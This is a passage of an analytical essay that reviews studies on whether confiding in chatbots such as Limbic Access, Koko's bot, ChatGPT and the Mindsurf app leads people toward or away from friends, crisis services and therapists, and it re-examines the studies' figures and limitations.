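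The timing also differs. Expressive writing experiments mostly concern old events, and Kacewicz and colleagues advise clinicians to wait at least one or two months after an upheaval before using the technique. In surveys after the 1989 earthquake near San Francisco, people talked about it a great deal for two or three weeks and very little by the fourth, but kept thinking about it often for about eight weeks. Someone who writes in the sixth week is unlikely to be replacing a conversation, because friends have mostly stopped talking about the event. But people can open a chatbot on the first night, when they would otherwise be most likely to call someone. The surveys also suggest that a chatbot might do the least harm to human contact in the weeks when people are still preoccupied but have run out of willing listeners.

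Pennebaker and Beall's participants wrote for only an hour in total, over four days. A few kept writing on their own, which shows that even private writing can become a habit. But a diary cannot give its owner a better response than expected, so we can learn almost nothing from three or four writing sessions about the path dependence that Shi and colleagues describe.

A journaling app that replies to only some of its users would make a better test than a diary alone. Researchers could ask people who had recently had bad news to write in the same app every evening for two months. Half of these writers would receive AI replies and half would receive none, while a third group would not write. Everyone would record whom they had talked to about the news. If both groups of writers confided in friends more than the people who did not write, putting the news into words would be the likely cause.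 If only those who received replies confided less, the replies would be replacing friends. At first, the researchers would need to keep the AI from suggesting that people contact someone, because a reply that ends with "have you told your sister?" combines two treatments, an answer and a referral.

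## Chatbots that refer people to clinicians

Some chatbots ask people about their distress mainly to refer them to a clinician or a helpline. Limbic Access takes referrals for public therapy services in England, and researchers have built other chatbots for people who are suicidal or have an eating disorder. It should be relatively easy to learn whether people who confide in these chatbots go on to see a professional, because clinics record who contacts them and who turns up.

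### A referral form that talks

NHS Talking Therapies is England's public programme of psychological treatment for anxiety and depression. In 2021 it received referrals for about 1.74 million people, 72% of whom had referred themselves (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2023, *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment*). People can usually refer themselves by phone or through a form on the local service's website.

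When someone visits the website of a service that uses the chatbot Limbic Access, a chat window opens. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) describes what happens next. The chatbot checks the visitor's age and location, and directs anyone who is ineligible elsewhere. It then collects the details needed for a referral and asks whether the visitor would like to add anything about their mental health. About 97% do, describing their symptoms in their own words and completing standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and how much their problems interfere with daily life. The chatbot attaches all of this to the patient's electronic record, where the clinician who carries out the first assessment can read it. Some patients can also book that assessment in the chat.

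An ordinary web form is harder to find than the Limbic Access chatbot and doesn't respond to what people write. Services also tend to leave the clinical questionnaires until the first assessment, usually a phone call, so people who use Limbic Access tell a machine things they would otherwise have told a person first. Its AI adapts the clinical questions and writes sympathetic replies. *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, a review on the mental health research website The Mental Elf, reports that people in a separate randomised experiment rated Limbic Access above both a web form and a simpler chatbot without AI. However, those participants were only imagining that they needed a referral.

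### Nine extra referrals for every hundred

Habicht and colleagues, most of whom worked for the company that makes Limbic Access, published their study of real referrals in *Nature Medicine* in 2024. They matched each of 14 services that had adopted the chatbot with a similar service that used a web form instead, and compared referrals in the three months before and after each launch. The launches happened at different times, so a seasonal rise is unlikely to explain the results.

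| Referrals | Three months before | Three months after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 services that adopted the chatbot | 30,690 | 36,070 | 5,380 |
| 14 matched services | 30,425 | 32,240 | 1,815 |

The published increases are 15% with the chatbot and 6% without it, so the chatbot probably brought in about nine extra referrals for every 100 a service used to receive. The effect may be slightly larger, because the raw counts rose from 30,690 to 36,070, an increase of 17.5%. The published 15% seems to be the increase as a share of the later total. On the raw counts, the chatbot brought in about 3,550 extra referrals, or roughly 250 per service over three months.

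The study's sample of 129,400 patients is the sum of all four figures in the table. Only 28% of these patients contacted a service that had the chatbot at the time, and some of those will have phoned or been referred by a doctor instead of using the chatbot. The difference between the two groups of services was highly statistically significant, but the test treated every referral as independent. Each service adopted the chatbot as a whole, so the comparison is effectively between 14 services and 14 others. A publicity campaign at two or three services could have added hundreds of referrals.

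Referrals rose faster among some minority groups. Sin (2024), in *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals*, a commentary published alongside the study, reports that referrals rose by 29% among people from ethnic minorities and 179% among non-binary people. Limbic's own summary, *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, adds that they rose by 39% among Asian people and 40% among Black people. In the matched services, referrals rose by 8% among Asian people and 4% among Black people, and fell by 5% among non-binary people.

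The 179% rise in referrals among non-binary people seems to involve a small number of people. The study's preprint put the rise at 235%, and the width of its confidence interval implies roughly 100 non-binary people before the launches and 335 after, across all 14 services. That change is too large to attribute to chance, but it accounts for only about 4% of the overall increase. Some of it may also reflect better records. If the chatbot asked about gender more consistently than staff did on the phone, the number of patients recorded as non-binary would rise even if the same people came. The increase among ethnic minorities is more reliable because the same method of estimation implies several thousand referrals.

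### What users said about it

To find out why referrals had risen, Habicht and colleagues analysed comments that people left after referring themselves. About 29% of the chatbot's 157,416 users left a comment, and 42,332 of the comments were long enough to use. One researcher read 4,000 of them, and the team settled on nine themes. They then trained software to sort the rest, which it did with moderate accuracy. The software classed 89% of the comments as positive. People most often praised the chatbot's convenience. The next most common themes, in order, were hope from taking a first step, not having to deal with a human, and realising that they needed help.

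Non-binary and other gender-minority users mentioned the absence of a human more often than men and women did, and bisexual users did so more often than heterosexual users. Asian and Black users were more likely than White users to mention realising that they had a problem or needed treatment. These comments fit two of the proposed mechanisms for rehearsal, that a machine might make disclosure less frightening and that it might show people that a problem is serious. But Sin points out that the web form involved no human either, so the absence of a human can't by itself explain why the chatbot did better. Sin suggests that the chatbot may have seemed "alongside" people as they worked through a long list of difficult questions, which many might otherwise have abandoned.

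The comments are thin evidence for any of this. They averaged 51 characters, according to The Mental Elf, which is too short to explain much, and they came only from people who had finished. Rollwage and colleagues looked at feedback from 32 former patients who had tested the chatbot. Twelve found the number of questions long or potentially overwhelming, and eight found the questions emotionally hard. Anyone who quit for either reason left no comment. The comments also exclude anyone who felt better after describing their symptoms and decided against therapy, which is the outcome expected under the relief argument for substitution. To look for such people, researchers would need to know how many visitors began a chat and never sent a referral.

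### How much of the increase the chatbot caused

Services chose whether to buy the chatbot rather than being assigned it at random, so those that bought it may have been keener on new technology or keener to find patients. Habicht and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that none of the services adopted it as part of a wider digital programme and that referrals rose when it launched. They also note that the main outcome came from national records that every service has to submit, not from data the company collected. These reasonable replies make it likely that the chatbot caused some of the increase, though the authors' shares in the company are a good reason to want an independent replication.

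A more basic limitation for the rehearsal hypothesis is that everyone who used Limbic Access was already on a therapy service's website. Most had presumably recognised a problem and begun to look for help, and the chatbot made it easier to contact the service. A better web form might have the same effect, and it would be odd to call filling in a form a rehearsal for disclosure. The study also leaves out people who never visit such websites. Sin notes that these include many people with the most severe symptoms, little money or no internet access.

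Sin's main objection is to the outcome. The chatbot got more people to complete a referral properly, but Sin asks "to what end?" If a service has no more therapists than before, extra referrals may only move the bottleneck from the website to the waiting list.

### From referral to attendance

Rollwage and colleagues report that in 2021–22, 31% of referrals to NHS Talking Therapies dropped off the waiting list before treatment began. At that rate, nine extra referrals would produce about six extra patients in treatment. Habicht and colleagues do not account for this dropout in their preprint when they estimate that about 14,000 additional patients "found their way into treatment" because of the chatbot. Their estimate is roughly 9% of everyone who had used the chatbot, and at best it counts extra referrals.

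Habicht and colleagues found that the share of patients who received an assessment changed no differently in services with the chatbot than in those without it. The Mental Elf reports the same for waiting times. This is encouraging, because if the share holds steady as patient numbers rise, more people are assessed. Suppose a service had assessed 70 of every 100 patients. If none of the nine extra people had turned up, it would have assessed 70 of 109, or 64%. With only 14 pairs of services, though, the study might have missed a drop of that size.

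Rollwage and colleagues followed individual patients further, studying 64,862 people who contacted nine services run by one provider, Everyturn Mental Health, between November 2021 and August 2022. A third had come through the chatbot, and the rest had phoned, used a web form, or come through a GP or another health service.

| Everyturn patients | Came through the chatbot | Came another way |
|---|---|---|
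| Average length of first assessment | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| Average wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Average wait for treatment | 75.6 days | 80.6 days |
| Dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |
| Moved to a different level of treatment | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Recovered, among those who finished treatment | 58% | 27.4% |

It would be very surprising if a referral tool doubled recovery, and the differences may instead reflect who used the chatbot. Patients chose their own route, and those who used the chatbot had milder problems on average. Rollwage and colleagues adjusted for severity, measured by the level of treatment the service assigned. They could not adjust for age, ethnicity or anything else, because the provider had withheld those details about patients who came another way to protect their anonymity. Patients whose GP persuaded them to try therapy may also have been less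 motivated than those who sought it themselves.

Another comparison in the same paper suggests that selection matters a great deal. About 3% of chatbot users gave only the minimum details, so their clinicians received no questionnaires or symptom descriptions. Among the 153 of them who finished treatment, 46.9% recovered, compared with 58.7% of the chatbot users who gave full information. Rollwage and colleagues take this as evidence that the information helps clinicians, and perhaps it does. But 46.9% is still far above the 27.4% for patients who came another way. Most of the gap between chatbot users and other patients therefore remained even when clinicians learned almost nothing from the chatbot, which is hard to explain unless chatbot users were already more likely to recover.

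Rollwage and colleagues reply that providers using Limbic Access have also improved their overall recovery rates more than similar providers without it, which should not happen if the chatbot merely attracted patients who would have recovered anyway. This is a good argument, but it relies on another study of a product that most of the team had a stake in. They agree that a randomised trial would settle the question, but say it would be costly and much smaller.

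Patients who had confided in the chatbot spent nearly 13 minutes less talking to a clinician at their first assessment, but it is unclear what was cut. If clinicians would have spent that time reading out questionnaires, little may have been lost. Rollwage and colleagues hope that clinicians will use what they already know to build a better relationship with the patient. Recordings of assessments, like those made in the trials on partner violence, would show whether the conversations had lost anything more important than questionnaires.

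### Answering people's reasons for not calling

The best experiment on automated referral involved people who had not sought a clinician. Koko was an app on which users posted about stressful situations and other users replied. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) describes how the app randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions in August and September 2017. Software then identified 1,580 people whose posts suggested a crisis, with human moderators reviewing the doubtful cases. The most common concerns were suicidal thoughts and self-injury.

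All of these people saw a list of crisis services, such as a suicide hotline or a text line. The control version showed only the list, while in the other version the app's bot also asked how likely they were to use the services. Only 21.8% chose "very likely". The rest could pick from five common reasons for avoiding crisis services and read a few sentences in response. Someone who feared that a call would bring the police, for example, learned that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

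The app later asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services, and people typically replied about 11 hours after seeing the list. Of those who answered, 48.9% of the group with the extra step said yes, compared with 39.8% of the control group, a relative increase in reported use of 23% (95% confidence interval 3% to 46%). But only 41% of participants answered. If everyone who did not answer had used none of the services, the rates would be 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra person using a crisis service for every 23 who received the extra step.

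This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than anything on Limbic Access, and the extra step required almost no resources. The outcome measure is weaker, since nobody checked with the crisis services whether people had used them. The same bot recommended the services and later asked whether people had tried them, so those it had pressed harder may have felt more obliged to say yes. People could also have counted opening a link as trying a service. Among people who had told the bot they were not in crisis, 40.7% later reported using a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues infer that some of them had been in crisis, but people might equally have answered the question loosely. Morris was a co-founder of Koko.

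Like DISCOVER, the experiment tested only the effect of the machine's reply, because both groups had already written about their distress. The results are also another reason for caution in using stated intentions to predict behavior. Among people who had said they were very likely to use a service, 69% reported doing so, compared with 43% of those who had said they were not.

A later attempt to use the same method failed. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) recruited 74 American adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts and sent them short surveys several times a day for two weeks. When someone reported more than minimal suicidal intent, a tool called ResourceBot offered crisis services, asked what might stop the person from using them and responded to the answer. It contacted 36 people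 a total of 221 times, at most once a day, and they opened and answered it 87% of the time. In follow-up surveys an hour later, none of them reported having used a crisis service.

If these participants had responded as Koko's users said they did, a dozen or more would have contacted a service. The short follow-up may have missed a few, and three people did report in their daily surveys that they had used some kind of crisis support. Participants' past experience probably matters more. A third of them had called a crisis line before, and on average they rated its helpfulness at about 1 out of 5. After seeing ResourceBot, the most common reason participants gave for not using the services was that the services would not help. A chatbot that corrects mistaken beliefs about the police can do little for people who remember a bad call accurately. Coppersmith and colleagues suggest offering a wider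 range of help, including ways of coping alone. This might suit these people better, but it might also send fewer of them to another person.

### Reminders after a screening test

More than 80% of people with an eating disorder in the United States never receive treatment, according to the National Institute of Mental Health's *Chatbot Encourages People With Eating Disorders to Seek Care*. Researchers at Washington University in St Louis designed a chatbot called Alex for people who had just screened positive for an eating disorder online. Early testers liked it, and some said they could open up more because they knew they were not talking to a person face to face.

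Alex had four optional parts: information about eating disorders, motivational interviewing, recommendations for particular kinds of treatment, and up to three check-ins over the following weeks. The first three parts took about 15 minutes in total, and each check-in took about three minutes.

In *Effects of Chatbot Components to Facilitate Mental Health Services Use*, Fitzsimmons-Craft, Rackoff and colleagues (2024) tested which of the chatbot's four parts worked. They randomly assigned 205 adults who were not in treatment to one of the 16 possible combinations of parts, including none and all four. This let them use the whole sample to judge each part, by comparing the half who received it with the half who did not. After up to 14 weeks, only the check-ins had made people more likely to report using mental health services.

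People who received motivational interviewing found the chatbot more helpful, but they were no more likely to report using services, and their motivation to change fell faster than other people's. Judging the method only by how helpful people found it would therefore have been misleading. A reminder did work, and it requires no confiding. Perhaps the people who enrolled already knew from a positive screening test that they had a problem, and mainly needed something to stop them putting off getting help.

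Even that result may not mean more contact with people. Participants were asked whether they had used "any type of mental health help", with a self-help app given as one example alongside counselling, according to the registry entry reproduced in trials.co's *Treatment Uptake Chatbot for Eating Disorders*. A woman who moved from Alex to a meditation app would therefore count as having used help. Since everyone received at least a basic version of the chatbot, the trial also could not show whether people would have sought more or less help without it.

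In other studies, it has been hard to measure whether people use the help a chatbot suggests. Kosyluk, Baeder and colleagues (2024), in *Mental Distress, Label Avoidance, and Use of a Mental Health Chatbot*, offered a chatbot named Tabatha to American adults in an online survey. It screened them for depression and suggested resources ranging from web pages to crisis lines. Of the 222 people who agreed to use it, 168 finished the screening and 56 received a follow-up text two weeks later. Nine opened the text, and five said they had used the resources. All five found them helpful, but nine people are too few to estimate a referral rate.

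Tabatha did attract people whom clinics tend to miss. Among the 83 participants who said they were currently distressed, those who felt more ashamed of seeking help were more willing to try the chatbot. Kosyluk and colleagues see it as a way to reach people who avoid treatment because they don't want to be labelled mentally ill. That could work if the chatbot leads them to a clinician. But a private chat also lets them get some help while still avoiding the label, so the finding is also consistent with the substitution hypothesis.

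No randomised trial of a referral chatbot seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The Washington University team has moved from referral to treatment. WashU's *Eating disorder chat tool could improve access to care* (2025) announced a trial with about 800 people who have eating disorders and are not in treatment, in which a chatbot will guide them through a form of cognitive behavioural therapy. This makes sense where clinicians are scarce, but anyone who could have found a clinician would be using a chatbot designed to take that clinician's place.

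### Handing people on and keeping them talking

The studies of Limbic Access, Alex and the Koko bot show that a machine designed to get people to contact a service can somewhat increase the number who do. They do not test whether confiding in a machine has this effect, because none of them compared people who confided with similar people who had no chance to. The English study mostly compared the chatbot with another way of making the same referral, and the two randomised trials compared each machine with a version of it that had fewer features.

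A general-purpose chatbot is more likely than these programmes to replace human help. Limbic Access has a limited set of questions and finishes by sending the referral or booking an assessment. Its customers are therapy services, which want patients to arrive. Someone who tells ChatGPT about the same symptoms can carry on for hours and return the next night, forming a habit that a referral chatbot leaves little time for.

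Koko comes closest to the other kind of machine, because its users could keep posting after seeing the list of crisis services. When asked what might stop them from using those services, 53% of hesitant users said they just wanted to chat. On Koko that meant chatting with other people, so they were choosing informal human help over formal help. A modern chatbot could satisfy the same wish without involving another person. That wouldn't necessarily keep people from calling a crisis service, since many of them might not have called anyway.

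English therapy services could test this unusually well, because they record attendance and their patients wait about 11 weeks for treatment. A service could offer a conversational chatbot to a random half of new patients during the wait, then compare how many in each half came to their first session. In *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with people waiting for eating disorder treatment and measured their motivation for treatment, among other outcomes. But their chatbot followed fixed rules and delivered only one session, which gave people little chance to come to rely on it. A patient who could talk to a chatbot every night for 11 weeks might arrive with a clearer account of the problem, or might decide not to come.

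## Randomised experiments with present-day chatbots

Researchers have also begun to randomly assign people to talk with present-day chatbots that can hold a free conversation. Random assignment deals with the selection problem, but the trials measured different outcomes. In some, participants reported whom they would rather talk to next time. In others, they reported on their loneliness or social life, and in one, they reported whether they had seen a therapist.

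### Choosing a listener twice

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested how one conversation affects the choice of the next confidant. In two experiments, American adults recalled a pleasant or unpleasant emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them an AI or human partner, told them which it was, and had them exchange text messages with it for five minutes. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o in the first experiment and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the second. The human partners were other paid participants, who received the same instructions as the AI to be supportive and empathetic.

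Afterwards, participants chose whether to talk to an AI or a human stranger the next time they had a significant emotional experience. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The difference appeared both in people who had initially wanted an AI and in those who had wanted a human. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, because people became more likely to choose whichever kind of partner they had happened to get.

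The paper reports how many people in each group had chosen an AI at the start, and comparing the choices before and after makes it less clear that five minutes with an AI draws people away from one another.

| Share choosing an AI | Talked to an AI (529 people) | Talked to a human stranger (415 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 67.7% | 62.2% |
| Afterwards, for next time | 70.1% | 45.5% |

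Talking to an AI hardly changed the overall share of people who wanted to talk to an AI. Some who had wanted a human switched to AI, but nearly as many switched the other way. Talking to a stranger cut the share choosing AI by about 17 percentage points, which accounts for most of the gap between the two groups. The experiments are therefore better evidence that talking to a person makes people more willing to talk to a person again than that talking to a machine makes them less willing.

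The most likely reason for the change is that human listeners were less judgmental than participants expected. Before the conversation, participants rated a human as more judgmental than an AI by 1.32 points on a seven-point scale. Those who then talked to a human rated that person 1.23 points less judgmental than they had predicted, a drop nearly as large as the original gap. This supports the idea that talking to humans corrects exaggerated fears, and that people who always confide in a machine miss the correction. It also suggests that the correction can be quick, although participants rated only one listener, who had been told to be kind, and they may still have expected other people to be judgmental.

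The stranger did less well on emotional support. People who had wanted a human and got one received 0.69 points less support than they had expected. The AI exceeded expectations by 1.07 points, whichever partner people had wanted. One reason may be that the human listeners wrote about 15 words per message, while the AI wrote about 57. Participants also wrote longer messages to the AI, about 29 words compared with 21 to the humans.

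Participants rated a conversation with the AI as more empathetic and enjoyable than one with a human only if they had chosen an AI. Those who had wanted a human but got an AI mostly rated the conversation about the same as people who had talked to a human did. Shi and colleagues used software to score the AI's replies and found no difference in empathy between the two groups, so the ratings differed because of how people received the replies. Someone who confides in ChatGPT at night because no friend is awake may get less from it than someone who prefers it. Yet after talking to an AI, even people who had wanted a human were more likely to choose an AI next time.

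The study lacks the most useful comparison for the rehearsal hypothesis. Participants re-rated only the partner they had talked to, so nobody who confided in an AI said whether they now expected less judgment from people. The researchers had asked everyone about human listeners beforehand and could have asked again afterwards.

The random assignment was also slightly imperfect. If the software could not find someone a human partner within three minutes, it switched them to the AI before they knew which kind of partner they were due to have. The researchers also dropped more conversations from the human group, because partners left or had technical trouble. This may be why the two groups already differed a little before they talked. The researchers report that including everyone who had talked to their assigned partner did not substantially change the results.

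### A stranger is not a friend

A much bigger limitation is that the human in these experiments was always a stranger. Confiding in a stranger has some of the advantages of confiding in a machine, because a stranger cannot gossip to the person's colleagues or bring the matter up later. But a stranger has no shared history with the person, does not know the other people involved, and will not phone the next day to ask how things went.

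The wording of the question seems to matter a great deal. In a longer trial in the same paper, Shi and colleagues asked about discussing personal issues and listed "human" as an answer without specifying who. Participants could pick more than one answer, and before the trial began, 82.1% picked a human and 25.4% picked a chatbot. In the five-minute experiments, where the only human option was another participant, about two-thirds picked the AI. Different people answered different questions, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to the word "stranger", but Shi and colleagues also suggest that people offered "human" may have been thinking of someone close to them or a therapist.

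So the five-minute experiments are mainly evidence about the choice between a chatbot and an anonymous human listener, such as another user of a peer-support app. They provide little evidence about whether a man who confides in Claude will stop confiding in his brother. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the results might differ if the alternative were a friend.

### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

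In the longer trial, OpenAI and researchers at the MIT Media Lab followed 981 American adults who used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to discuss a given personal subject each day, a given non-personal subject, or anything they chose. They also varied whether people typed or spoke.

On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose for venting or talking about personal issues. The options were a chatbot, a human online, a human in person, and no preference, and participants could select more than one. Shi and colleagues counted anyone who selected either human option as choosing a human.

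| Would choose, before → after | Personal subjects | Any subject | Non-personal subjects | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot | 31.6% → 43.2% | 24.9% → 34.4% | 20.2% → 19.0% | 25.4% → 31.9% |
| A human | 82.6% → 72.3% | 80.5% → 75.1% | 83.1% → 81.6% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The main figures in two papers on these data differ because they cover different groups of participants. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, from June 2026, reports that preference for humans dropped by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. These changes are in percentage points, although the paper writes them as percentages, and they cover only the people who discussed personal subjects. Relative to their starting levels, preference for humans fell by about an eighth in this group and preference for AI rose by more than a third. The August paper's main figures average all three groups, including one where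 almost nothing changed. In that average, preference for humans fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (5.6 percentage points) and preference for AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9% (6.5 points).

This trial isolates the effect of confiding better than most research on referral chatbots. Both the personal and the non-personal group talked to the same machine every day, and the main difference was whether they talked about themselves. After allowing for starting preference for AI, the personal group had 0.56 times the non-personal group's odds of choosing a human at the end (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.83). The odds were also lower among people who could discuss anything, but that difference was not statistically significant. Their preference for AI clearly rose, even though only about 10% of their conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group. A little personal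 talk may be enough to change preferences, or people may warm to a chatbot more when they can choose the subject.

The fall in preference for humans is harder to interpret because participants could tick several answers. A person could add a chatbot while still choosing humans, which would fit the idea of a supplement. A person who moved from "human, in person" to "no preference" would add to the fall, even if they were as willing as before to talk to a friend. After a month of daily personal conversations with ChatGPT, nearly three-quarters of the group still chose a human.

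The groups also may not have been fully comparable. Before any conversations, 31.6% of the personal group said they would choose a chatbot for personal issues, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were about the same size, chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap. Dropout may explain it, because the researchers enrolled 2,539 people but analysed only the 981 who stuck to the daily tasks and completed the surveys. People who disliked discussing their private lives with a chatbot had more reason to quit the personal group, leaving those who were keener on it. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preference for AI, but nobody knows how the preferences of those who left would have changed. If they would have kept preferring humans, the published figures overstate the effect.

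Within the trial, people who shared more problems or feelings were more likely to choose AI afterwards and less likely to choose a human. The same was true of people whose chatbot expressed more empathy or offered support resources more often. ChatGPT probably offered resources mostly to people who were struggling, so the last finding does not mean that mentioning a helpline puts people off human help. The researchers randomly assigned the subject of conversation, but not how troubled people were or how the chatbot replied.

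### Preferences moved, but social life did not clearly change

In another paper on the same trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues found that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness or on how much people socialised. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot had worse outcomes, including more loneliness and less socialising.

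These results can both be right, because the two papers measured different things. With about 330 people in each group, a fall of 10.3 percentage points means that about 34 more people in the personal group stopped choosing a human than started. If each of those 34 had one fewer personal conversation with a friend that month, the group average would fall by a tenth of a conversation per person, which a general questionnaire about social life could not detect. The shift in preference could be the beginning of a change in behaviour that takes longer than 28 days to appear, or it could be a change of opinion about chatbots that never affects whom people call.

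The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Its random comparisons show whether the subject or type of conversation made a difference, but they would miss any effect that daily use of ChatGPT had on all the groups alike. For example, if daily use had cut everyone's time with their families by ten minutes a day, the comparisons would not have shown it.

The link between heavier use and worse outcomes is weaker evidence, even though it comes from a randomised trial, because participants chose whether to continue beyond the five minutes a day that the researchers asked for. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT for an hour a night and also been lonelier by the end. Heavy use may have made some people withdraw, but this comparison has the same problems of selection and reverse causation as a survey.

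A smaller trial, Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), did have a comparison group without a chatbot. For ten minutes a day over 21 days, 183 people either chatted with a companion chatbot, designed to act as a friend or partner, or played word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health, loneliness or relationships. With about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a fairly large effect, of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more. A large decline in social life over three weeks is therefore unlikely, but a modest change in either direction is possible.

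People may also have differed in ways the average doesn't show. Participants who attributed more human qualities to the chatbot reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. Those who most wanted social connection were the most likely to see it as human. These are associations, however, and people who already thought of the chatbot as a companion may have been more inclined to believe it had changed their lives.

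In a Canadian experiment, researchers assigned each university student to text a chatbot that acted as a caring friend, text an unfamiliar first-year student, or write a one-sentence journal entry each day (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). After two weeks, the students who had texted another student were less lonely than before, but loneliness did not change among those who had texted the chatbot. Both texting groups exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*, so the amount of texting does not explain the difference.

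This counts somewhat against the relief argument for substitution, because the students who texted the chatbot stayed about as lonely as before and so had just as much reason to seek company. The experiment also shows what people would lose by turning to a chatbot instead of a person, even a person they hardly knew. But the students were not necessarily confiding anything distressing, and the researchers arranged the human contact, whereas a lonely student outside the experiment would first have had to find someone willing to text every day.

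Some trials have measured what people did but not whom they spoke to. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (2025), Lennart Luettgau and colleagues had adults in the UK discuss their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About three-quarters later reported following its advice, but their longer-term wellbeing was no better than that of people who had only chatted casually with it. The trial shows that one conversation with a chatbot can affect behaviour. But someone who made up with a sister on its advice would count the same as someone who took up running, so the trial does not show whether people had more or less contact with others as a result.

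### An app and a therapist in Mexico

The most direct test of whether a machine replaces professional help is *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (2026), by the University of Texas at Austin economists Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez. They gave Mexican women free access to an AI mental health app and found that it did not crowd out psychotherapy. Women with the app were more likely to see a therapist than women without it.

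The app, Mindsurf, includes a chatbot, a mood diary, self-assessments, and recorded and guided exercises. It uses methods from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and return to activities that improve their mood. Its makers restrict the chatbot to mental health topics. Users can talk to the chatbot freely, but it also steers them toward exercises, so the app is more like a self-help course with a chatbot than like ChatGPT.

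Angelucci and colleagues recruited women through Facebook and Instagram advertisements about emotional wellbeing in April and May 2025. Participants were aged 18 to 50 and had at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, no postgraduate education and a household income below about $1,435 a month. The researchers randomly assigned 983 women to get the app immediately and 981 to wait six months for it. About 31% had seen a psychotherapist in the previous year, so the group was familiar with professional help, though it was not easy for most of them to get.

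Most of the women tried the app, but few kept using it. About 87% of those offered it downloaded it, and 82% used it in the first week. Only 36% were still using it in the eighth week and about 10% in the twenty-sixth. Women who had access for the full six months used it for an average of about four hours in total.

In surveys after one, two and six months, the researchers asked both groups whether they had attended any session with a psychologist, psychiatrist or therapist in the previous 30 days. The confidence intervals below are calculated from the standard errors in the paper.

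| Saw a therapist in the past month | Women without the app | Increase with the app, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| After one month | 15% | 3.2 (0.1 to 6.3) |
| After two months | 16% | 5.4 (2.1 to 8.7) |
| After six months | 15% | 7.6 (4.1 to 11.1) |
| All three surveys combined | 15% | 5.2 (3.2 to 7.2) |

Across the three surveys, this is an increase of about a third, or one extra woman seeing a therapist in a given month for every 19 offered the app. Women offered the app also had more sessions. After six months, those without it averaged 0.51 sessions in the past month, and the app added 0.29. The effect seems to have grown over time, but the difference between the first and last surveys could be due to chance.

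Even the lower end of the combined interval is an increase of 3.2 points. Some women may have given up therapy because they had the app, but if so, more started or continued because of it. The women who waited for the app show what would have happened without it, a comparison that a survey of chatbot users lacks.

### Whether the increase is real

The figures are the women's own reports and were not checked against clinic records. A woman who had enjoyed the app might have wanted to seem conscientious, or might have counted the AI as a therapist. The second explanation doesn't fit the timing well, because the difference was largest at six months, when hardly anyone was still using the app. Mindsurf could also connect users with online therapists, but only four women used this option, so it does not explain the increase.

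To check whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, Angelucci and colleagues also told a random subset of women the study's main hypothesis. This did not make the app's apparent effects any larger. Nearly everyone answered the first two surveys and 82% answered the last, with no sign that dropout differed between the groups. The authors declare no financial interest in the app, unlike most of the team behind the Limbic Access studies.

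The comparison group was on a waiting list for the app and received nothing in the meantime, so any free and encouraging programme might have led as many women to a therapist, even one that couldn't hold a conversation. Women in both groups could also use ChatGPT whenever they liked. The trial therefore measures the effect of adding Mindsurf to whatever help women already had. That is useful for a health service to know, but it does not show how having a machine to confide in compares with having none.

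### Why an app might lead to therapy

The app improved the women's mental health by about 0.29 standard deviations on a combined measure, and 50% of those who had it were at least moderately depressed, compared with 62% of the others. Angelucci and colleagues propose that feeling better made some women more likely to get therapy, although relief would be expected to have the opposite effect. Finding a therapist, paying for sessions and turning up are hard for someone who is exhausted and cannot concentrate, so a partial recovery could make therapy manageable.

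The researchers reasoned that if the app was replacing therapy, this would be most visible among women with mild symptoms, who might no longer need a therapist once the app had helped. They therefore compared women by how distressed they had been at the start. Among those with mild symptoms, the app increased therapy use by an estimated 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 4.8), which gives no sign of a fall. The estimated increase was 6.5 points among the moderately distressed (3.0 to 10.0) and 8.4 among the severely distressed (4.3 to 12.5).

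This pattern fits their explanation, but also others. Women with mild symptoms may have had little use for a therapist with or without the app. Those with worse symptoms may have learned from the self-assessments how serious their problem was. The severely distressed women who had the app also reported knowing better how to find a psychologist and make an appointment. Their own attitudes to mental illness did not change, which makes reduced shame a less likely reason. The women came to think their neighbours were slightly less prejudiced about mental illness, but this change was no larger in the more distressed groups.

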